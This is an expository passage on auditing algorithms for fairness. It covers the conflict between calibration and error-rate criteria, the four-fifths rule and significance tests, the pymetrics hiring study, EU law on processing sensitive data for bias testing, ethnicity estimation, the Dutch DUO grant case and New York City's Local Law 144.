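A better model can still improve several measures at once. Suppose the bank collects more useful data and reaches a PPV of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. The false positive rate falls to 8.9% in group A and 2.2% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 11.25 percentage points to 6.7. The false discovery rate halves, and the model identifies more defaulters. Repayers in group A still face four times the false positive rate of those in group B, because that ratio depends only on the base rates when PPV and TPR are equal across groups.

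A bank can also keep its scores calibrated and equalise one type of error, but Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Fairness and Calibration* that any method of doing this is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. Suppose repayers have an average score of 18% in group A and 12% in group B. The bank picks three-quarters of group B at random, or 750 people, and replaces their scores with 20%, the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, since about 20% of a random selection will default, and repayers in group B now average 18% too. But the new scores ignore what the bank knew about those 750 people, and nobody in group A has a better score. The average for defaulters in group B drops from 52% to 28%, compared with 82% in group A.

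The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right. In the Broward County, Florida, data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A larger share of Black reoffenders also had high-risk scores, which widened the gap.

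### Criticism of the criteria

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criticise equal error rates, calibration, and the older idea of ignoring sensitive attributes and their proxies. They argue that ignoring these attributes can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Addressing Fairness, Bias and Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* (2021) repeats their example that women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a score that leaves out gender overstates women's risk.

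Equalising error rates can also do harm. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 3.75%, the bank in the example would have to lend to many more people in that group, and some of them would default and damage their credit records.

Calibration, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Suppose 24% of applicants from one district default. Half have steady account histories and a risk of 8%, while the other half have a risk of 40%. A bank that ignores account histories gives everyone there a score of 24%. If ethnicity makes no further difference to default within the district, that score is calibrated for every ethnic group. With a threshold of 20%, the bank refuses everyone in the district, including the people whose risk is 8%. A lender that wanted to exclude a minority concentrated there could do so by ignoring account histories.

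Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and to treat people with equal risk alike, even though this usually produces unequal error rates. Their argument is persuasive for lending, where a loan that somebody can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. It is weaker for fraud inspections, because an honest claimant gains nothing from an inspection, however accurately the agency estimated her risk.

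Accurate estimates also need a sound target variable, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that neither calibration nor equalised odds corrects for biased records. The COMPAS data, for example, count new arrests rather than new crimes.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers, like lenders, rarely learn outcomes for the people they reject, but they can compare selection rates between groups. Under American hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold. A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

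The impact ratio depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, even though women fail five times as often. A company that hires 2% of men and 1.5% of women has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold, but the gap in hiring rates is only half a percentage point.

Which people an auditor compares also matters. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered a case against an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other staff were mostly white. It held that this contrast did not establish a case of disparate impact, and that the workers had to identify the particular hiring practice responsible. When claimants identify such a practice, the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business, but the claimants can still win if the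 employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

The rule has lost political support in Washington. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) contends that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers come under pressure to make decisions by race to avoid liability. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statute, Title VII, applied it to software as recently as *Title VII and AI* (2023), but now plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.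 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

Employers can still face disparate impact claims. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the opinion does not have the force of law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Auditors can keep calculating the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines.

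### Chance and small groups

Selection rates vary by chance. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% probability of selection, and an employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, a simulation study, found that the four-fifths rule often gave false alarms when the groups did not differ, and that adding a significance test removed many of them.

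A common test divides the difference in selection rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups have equal chances of selection, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Analysts call a result outside that range statistically significant.

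| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.83 |

A gap of 15 percentage points could easily be luck if each group has only 20 applicants. With 10,000 in each group, even a two-point gap is almost certainly not luck, though it may be too small to matter. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant z addresses both problems. In the example of the 50% tool, this reduces false alarms from 46% to about 4%.

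However, the significance test misses real disparities in small groups. If an employer's true selection rates for two groups were 50% and 35%, it would need about 170 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. A non-significant result from a small employer is therefore poor evidence that its tool treats the groups equally.

Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that courts apply these tests after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny, whereas developers now use them in advance as a goal for their models. This is risky because a developer who adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 on trial data has little margin when different people apply. A developer who aims only to avoid a significant result can also do so by testing on very few people.

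### Many tests and overlapping groups

An auditor who tests 100 jobs that all treat applicants equally should expect about five significant results by luck. One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each job, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had equal chances. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

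p-value in position k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05

She treats that result and all those ranked before it as significant. With 772 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.00006, and the fiftieth smallest below about 0.003. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to 5%. This share is the false discovery rate, calculated here for jobs rather than people.

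Testing only broad groups can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 minority men and 100 minority women apply for a job, and the employer selects 40, 60, 60 and 40 of them. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do white and minority applicants. But minority women have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with minority men or white women. (White men are equally badly off here, which a test for minority women alone would miss.)

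Dividing people into smaller groups soon leaves too few in each to test. Four ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 48 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average about 21 per combination. An auditor can combine several years of decisions, if the model has not changed, or choose in advance a few combinations that other evidence suggests are at risk.

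### One vendor's recommendations to 156 employers

Combining data from different jobs is more dangerous, as Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics shows. They obtained 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model therefore measured how closely applicants resembled existing staff, which is not the same as how well they would do the job. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of all applicants.

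The researchers looked first at all the recommendations together, as pymetrics had done in an earlier analysis, and then at each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Applicants | Selection rate, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
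|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 | 0.8% |

The overall impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet 10.62% of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, and 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. Without the correction for multiple tests, the figure would be 136 positions, or 17.6%. The researchers think the uncorrected number may matter too, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

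A simplified example explains how the overall rate can hide this. Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse and a bank.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Bank | 40 of 200 (20%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The vendor looks fair overall, but the bank's impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.4. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidance calls for analyzing each job separately, although New York City's audit law appears to let vendors combine data from several employers. In their data, adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical jobs (8 of 48 positions) and in business and finance (16 of 115) than in sales (2 of 64).

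If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for every position with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. In their public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers write that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%. They also write that these tools increase racial bias, which goes beyond their evidence because they did not observe how the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

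Few positions had adverse impact by gender alone: 17 on women and one on men. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and Black men sent 35.4% of theirs to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, probably in part because the most successful of eight combinations of race and gender will usually have a higher selection rate than the most successful of four racial groups.

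These disparities arose even though pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model it builds. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers examined seven models and found that the training process included a constraint against adverse impact. The actual applicants may have differed from the people in the company's tests, since a model that passes on one set of people can still fail on another. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the information to check this. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*).

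Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, and the data contained no names that could be used to estimate the race of the others. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect they missed some adverse impact. People who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the results in either direction. Many applicants were outside the United States, so Title VII may not apply to the jobs they wanted.

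The researchers also did not see who got the jobs, though with an average of 2,404 applications per position, employers probably rejected most people whom the model did not recommend. They had no measure of whether people with high scores did the work better, so they can't tell whether an employer could justify the disparities or whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

### Rejection by every employer

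When many employers use one vendor, the vendor's models may reject the same people repeatedly. Applicants to pymetrics positions could take the tests only once every 330 days, and the company reused their results for later applications. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so an applicant to both would get the same score.

The average rejection rate in the data was 41.8%. If four positions each rejected applicants at that rate independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴). The actual share among people with four applications was 10%. Among people with ten applications, 4% were rejected every time, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions were independent. But few people applied that often. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% is roughly 20 people.

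Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is limited because the economists made their applicants about equally attractive. Real applicants vary in ability, so even employers who judged them separately would tend to reject some of the same people. Without a measure of ability, Bommasani and colleagues can't determine how much of the repeated rejection comes from employers sharing a vendor.

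The researchers checked whether people failed everywhere only because they had applied for unsuitable jobs. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Each of these applicants got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying to random positions from a more realistic range, linked by shared applicants to the positions they had actually applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

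## Auditing when sensitive attributes are not recorded

To compare selection rates, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. Pymetrics had this information for about 40% of its applicants, and Leyla Demir's bank has none because it never asked. Many other organisations also lack it. Data-protection law restricts what they may collect, and some would rather not hold data that could leak or that a plaintiff could use against them. Applicants may also leave the question blank because they suspect the answer will affect the decision. In the United States, credit rules generally bar lenders from asking car-loan applicants about their race, although mortgage lenders have to collect this information.

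### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, are race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political, religious and philosophical views, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data that identify someone. The list does not include gender or age, so Leyla's bank could ask about her gender under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it would need an exception to record her ethnicity or her illness.

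One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another, in Article 9(2)(g), covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, permits such processing for bias testing. This permission originally covered only providers (the companies that develop a system) and only high-risk systems, a category that includes most tools for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and deployers, the organisations that use a system. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

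Under Article 4a, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
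- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

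To rely on the exception, deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, must also be looking for biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for such biases otherwise. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the same amendment postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. These providers can already rely on the exception to prepare.

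It remains uncertain how strict the "strictly necessary" standard is. The EU's data-protection bodies asked legislators in January 2026 to keep it and define the scope clearly, as the National Law Review reports, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement reinstated it. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) analyses the same words in the old Article 10(5). Necessity normally means that no reasonably feasible, less intrusive method would work about as well. "Strictly" could mean that an organisation may use sensitive data only if detecting the bias without them is impossible.

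Some of the conditions complicate audits. A bank that hires an outside firm has to work out whether the firm counts as an "other party" under (d). Because of (e), a bank that corrects a bias this year may have to collect the data again to recheck next year. The exception also covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The points rule Leyla's bank might use instead of its model could therefore fall outside the exception.

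A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The proposal includes a new exception for sensitive data in AI, Article 9(2)(k), according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The Commission's version, as the Council describes it, applies only where an organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in its datasets anyway. This would not help an auditor, who uses the data on purpose. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, as White (2026) explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

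### The privacy case against collecting more

Governments have used population records to find and persecute people by race or religion, and a file that lists everybody's ethnicity makes this quick. Papageorgiou cites this history as a reason to consider direct collection especially risky. A company's file could leak, or another department could find a use for it. A bank's fraud team, for instance, might want to know which customers were born abroad. The safeguards in Article 4a reduce these risks only if the organisation follows them, and the people in the file can't easily check whether it does.

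The opposing risk is that discrimination continues because nobody can measure it, as happened for more than ten years in the Dutch student-grant case described below. The privacy objections are stronger against a permanent ethnicity column in the decision-making organisation's database than against a one-off test on a sample that the auditor then deletes. The one-off test is also closer to what Article 4a permits.

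### Estimating ethnicity from surname and address

American auditors often estimate race instead of asking for it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, taken from census tables. It then updates that share according to where the person lives:

P(minority | surname, area) = P(minority | surname) × P(area | minority) / [P(minority | surname) × P(area | minority) + P(other | surname) × P(area | other)]

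Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority, and the applicant lives in District X, home to 80% of the minority and 10% of everybody else:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 = 84%

If the applicant lived elsewhere, the estimate would be 13%. The calculation assumes that within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption would fail if, for example, minority women who marry into the majority take their husbands' surnames and move out of District X. The method would then give them a very low probability of belonging to the minority.

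Even good probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of the disparity. For simplicity, suppose an auditor uses only addresses, so that each applicant in District X has a 67% probability of belonging to the minority and each applicant elsewhere has a 5% probability. One bank refuses everyone in District X and nobody else. A second bank ignores addresses, but its loan officers refuse 40% of minority applicants and 10% of other applicants in every district. The table shows the gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

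| | Bank that refuses by address | Bank that refuses by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 70 | 30 |
| Assign each applicant to the likelier group | 100 | 18 |
| Count each applicant as a fraction of both groups | 70 | 13 |
| Fit a straight line of refusals against probability | 163 | 30 |

Assigning everyone in District X to the minority exaggerates the gap at the first bank, because the auditor has sorted people by the same variable that the bank used to refuse them. At the second bank, it mixes refused minority applicants with majority neighbours who got loans, which hides much of the discrimination. Counting fractions gives the right answer only when ethnicity makes no difference to refusals among people with the same estimated probability. The straight line works in the opposite case, where refusals differ between areas only because the areas' ethnic mix differs. At the first bank,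 it gives a gap of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

Papageorgiou reports criticism that common estimation methods tend to overstate disparities, but they can also understate them, as with the second bank. An auditor rarely knows which kind of bank she is dealing with. In both examples, the true gap lies between the fractional and straight-line results, so she could report both as a range. Elzayn and colleagues did this for American tax audits, estimating that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

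In Europe, estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid Article 9 of the GDPR. Papageorgiou argues that an estimate of somebody's ethnicity is itself sensitive data, even when it is wrong, and that surnames and addresses can become sensitive when an auditor uses them to produce one. Estimation also requires more data about each person than asking them directly would, and they have no say in the answer. On the other hand, someone who steals a list of surnames and addresses must still estimate each person's ethnicity. An estimate can be more useful than a person's actual ethnicity when the bias depends on how others perceive them, as when an employer reacts to a name. Surnames can't be used to estimate disability.

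### Asking people

An organisation can also ask people to disclose their ethnicity or disability voluntarily, for use only in the audit. Under the GDPR, their consent must be explicit and freely given, which is harder to establish when, for example, the bank asking is about to decide on their loan. Good self-reported data give the most accurate comparison of groups, though Papageorgiou notes that the answers can contain errors too.

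The larger problem is that people who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, the bank whose loan officers refuse 80 of 200 minority applicants and 80 of 800 others might survey every applicant after the decision. If a fifth of the refused minority applicants reply, and half of everyone else does, the bank has replies from 16 refused and 60 approved minority applicants, a refusal rate of 21% instead of 40%. The rate for the others is still 10%, so the measured gap falls from 30 percentage points to 11. The bank could notice that something is wrong, because it refused 16% of all applicants but only 12% of those who replied, but it couldn't tell from these figures which group's refused applicants had replied less often.

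If a bank asks applicants about their sensitive attributes before it decides, a rejection cannot affect their response, but they have more reason to fear that the answer will count against them. An independent body could collect the answers and give the bank only totals. The survey can use a random sample of applicants, but the sample has to be large enough to include a useful number of people from small groups.

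### Official statistics and the Dutch student grants

A national statistics office may have records of where people and their parents were born. An agency can give the office its records, and the office can return counts for groups without disclosing anyone's origin. Auditors used this approach in the case of DUO, the Dutch education agency that pays student grants.

Some of these grants were only for students who lived away from their parents, and DUO wanted to catch those who gave a false address. From 2012 to 2023, it ranked students with a rule that gave more points to those who were in vocational education, were younger or had an address closer to their parents'. The total ranged from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then chose whom to investigate, mostly from the higher-risk categories. More than 350,000 students received a score, as Holstege, Jorgensen and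 colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

DUO did not record students' migration background. Journalists found that its investigators targeted students with a migration background strikingly often, and a review by the accounting firm PwC confirmed this, but these findings relied on surnames and personal assessments. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied counts to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that had been examining the score. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that the score labeled students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Staff then looked at social media and at who else lived at an address, and selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students with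 a low risk score, the ratio was 1.8.

An audit of the points rule alone would have missed most of the disparity in home visits. The statistics office cautioned that the counts could not show whether individual officials were prejudiced. Work instructions could also have contributed, for example if they excluded student houses from home visits and students with a migration background were less likely to live in one.

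To protect privacy, the office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten. For students whose distance from their parents was known, it reported how many had a non-European background in each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance (4 × 5 × 8). These counts are nearly enough to audit the score exactly, because students with the same combination got the same score. To audit the home visits, the office also has to know whom the staff selected, since staff could treat two such students differently.

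The same counts help explain how the rule disadvantaged students from migrant families. Students in vocational education and students living within 10 kilometres of their parents more often had a non-European background, and the rule gave both groups more points. Age alone had the opposite effect, because students over 22 more often had a non-European background but the rule gave more points to younger students. An exception was the youngest students living within a kilometre of their parents, many of whom had a non-European background.

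The Dutch data-protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for the disparity and had never evaluated how well the rule worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). The government apologised for indirect discrimination and promised compensation.

### Searching for badly treated clusters

If no statistics office can help, an auditor can look for groups of people that a system treats unusually, without deciding in advance what defines those groups. Holstege and colleagues tested one such method on the DUO data. Most of these researchers had worked for Algorithm Audit, which offers the method as a free tool.

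The method starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it picks the cluster in which the outcome (here, whether DUO rated a student high risk) varies most and splits it in two. Each half has a typical student, who has the most common education type, age band and distance band in that half. The method puts each student in the half whose typical student differs from them on fewer of these three characteristics, then updates the typical students and repeats the assignment. It stops splitting when further clusters would be too small.

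A search for the most unusual cluster will always find one, even in random data. To guard against this, the researchers formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also recommend a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three clusters, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.017.

The researchers used data from 2014, the last year in which students at all levels of education could get the grant. They left out 34,050 students whom the rule could not score, mostly because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. That left 214,599 students. The tool found three clusters, and the differences in their risk ratings were significant at the 0.1% level. The researchers then used the official counts to estimate the share of students in each cluster with a non-European background.

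| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | All at university, often aged 19–20, far from parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More often in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education, aged 15–18 or 25–50, close to parents |

The match is unsurprising, because the tool clustered students on the same three inputs that determined their scores. A rule that gives points for vocational education and a short distance will inevitably give high scores to a cluster of vocational students living near their parents. The tool had largely reproduced DUO's rule, which anyone at DUO could have read. The link between the cluster and migration came entirely from the official statistics. Without them, the cluster might equally have suggested discrimination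 against poorer students, and an expert would have had to guess which protected groups were overrepresented in it.

The clusters are also an imprecise proxy for origin. By the estimates in the table, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in cluster 3, and about half were in cluster 2. If origin had not affected the score within each cluster, 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others would have been rated high risk, a ratio of about 1.5. The official counts gave a ratio of about two, although they may not cover exactly the same students. An auditor who had only the clusters and an estimate of their ethnic make-up would therefore probably have understated the disparity.

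The method should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can read the rule, or when an auditor adds variables the model does not use. It could reveal a combination she would not have thought to test. But it can't detect different treatment of people who look the same in the data. Suppose DUO's staff had picked students for home visits by surname. If the auditor had only education, age and distance, two students with the same combination would always be in the same cluster, whatever their names.

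Holstege and colleagues compared risk ratings instead of errors because DUO had checked so few students. In the 2014 and 2019 data, only 3,179 of 298,882 students, about 1%, had an outcome from a manual review. That ruled out comparing false positive rates across the population, because almost all the honest students had not been checked. DUO had also selected the students it checked partly by the score under examination, so they were not a random sample.

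The recorded outcomes were also doubtful, because DUO did not need hard evidence to withdraw a grant. Erasmus Magazine reports that a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough. DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. If it had visited a random sample of students each year and required solid proof, it could have learned whether vocational students living near their parents gave false addresses more often than other students.

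## What auditors need to see, and why audits fall short

An auditor can find only the faults that show up in the material she receives. DUO's points rule, for example, did not show how staff chose whom to visit at home. Organisations often limit what auditors receive to protect trade secrets or people's privacy.

### Four levels of access

Each row of this table adds to the access in the rows above it.

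| What the auditor receives | Faults she can find | What she must miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for each group | Unequal selection rates, and unequal error rates if somebody recorded what happened later | The cause of a gap |
| The ability to submit test cases | Inputs that change the result, such as a name | A badly chosen target |
| The model and its training data | A poor target, biased labels, groups missing from the records | What staff do with the result |
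| The whole process, including staff instructions, overrides and appeals | Staff who follow the system for one group but not another, appeals that some people can't use | Outcomes and motives that nobody recorded |

At Leyla Demir's bank, an auditor with only the outcomes might notice that the bank refuses more women than men. If she could submit test cases, she could enter Leyla's application without the employment gap and see the result change. The training data would show her how the bank defined default. She would need the bank's internal records to learn how briefly the loan officer looked at the file.

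Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to submit test cases to a system. The auditor knows the exact inputs and outputs, so she can attribute the result to the system. The same test works on any type of model, costs relatively little to repeat and can take place before anyone uses the system. But Cen and Alur accept that test cases can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide enough evidence for a legal claim.

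Some faults lie entirely outside the model. Suppose a benefits agency scores 1,000 claimants with a migration background and 1,000 without one, and rates 800 in each group as low risk. Caseworkers are supposed to visit the high-risk claimants and pay the low-risk claims without a visit. They visit everyone rated high risk, but they also disregard the low-risk rating and visit 160 claimants with a migration background and 40 without one. The agency therefore visits 36% of claimants with a migration background and 24% of those without.

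An auditor who had only the scores would find no disparity. If she had only the list of visits, she would find a large disparity and probably blame the score, but she would find nothing wrong with it in test cases or training data. She needs the override records, which link each score to what the caseworker did next. She should also read the caseworkers' reasons for overriding the score, because some of the extra visits may have followed a credible tip-off.

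Companies often object that wider access would expose trade secrets, but Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything the developer used to build a model. The objection is also weaker for some information. A lender has good reason to hide the weights in its formula from competitors, but it would lose little by disclosing that the formula predicts missed payments or how often staff override the score. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public agencies' contracts with vendors to guarantee independent testing and access to documentation, change logs and incident reports.

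### Tests that the agency runs itself

Privacy law can limit access even when an organisation wants to cooperate. In January 2023, journalists asked Amsterdam for material on the welfare model it was developing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city quickly released its code and documents but could not legally share applicants' records. So the journalists designed their own tests, and the city ran them on the real records and returned only the total numbers of correct and mistaken flags by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, at several stages of the model's development.

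This arrangement gave outsiders much more than selection rates, without exposing anyone's file. Its main weakness is that the auditor has to trust the agency, which could return false numbers. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that Amsterdam had done so, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. In practice, though, the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

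An auditor can catch some errors by comparing totals. For example, the total number of flagged men and women should equal the total number of flagged citizens and non-citizens, unless some records lack either detail. She can also ask the agency to store a fixed copy of the data before it sees her tests. A careful forger could get around both precautions, but a regulator with the power to inspect a sample of files might stop them.

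Amsterdam cooperated voluntarily. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French family-benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool.

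The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor also reports how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown, and may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

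If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

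The audit does not have to cover disability, age or pregnancy. A video-interview tool that rejected every deaf applicant could therefore have a complete and lawful audit with no mention of deafness. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the omission of these three categories partly to industry lobbying.

The law also sets no maximum disparity. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap. But even with a much larger sample, this law would allow the employer to publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

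### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30% therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same tool's score and two interviews equal weight does not. The definition also excludes point-scoring rules written entirely by hand and the output of software that transcribes interviews, although transcription errors can lower a deaf applicant's score.

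This makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or sent notices by email. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, which prevents outsiders from counting the employers that don't comply.

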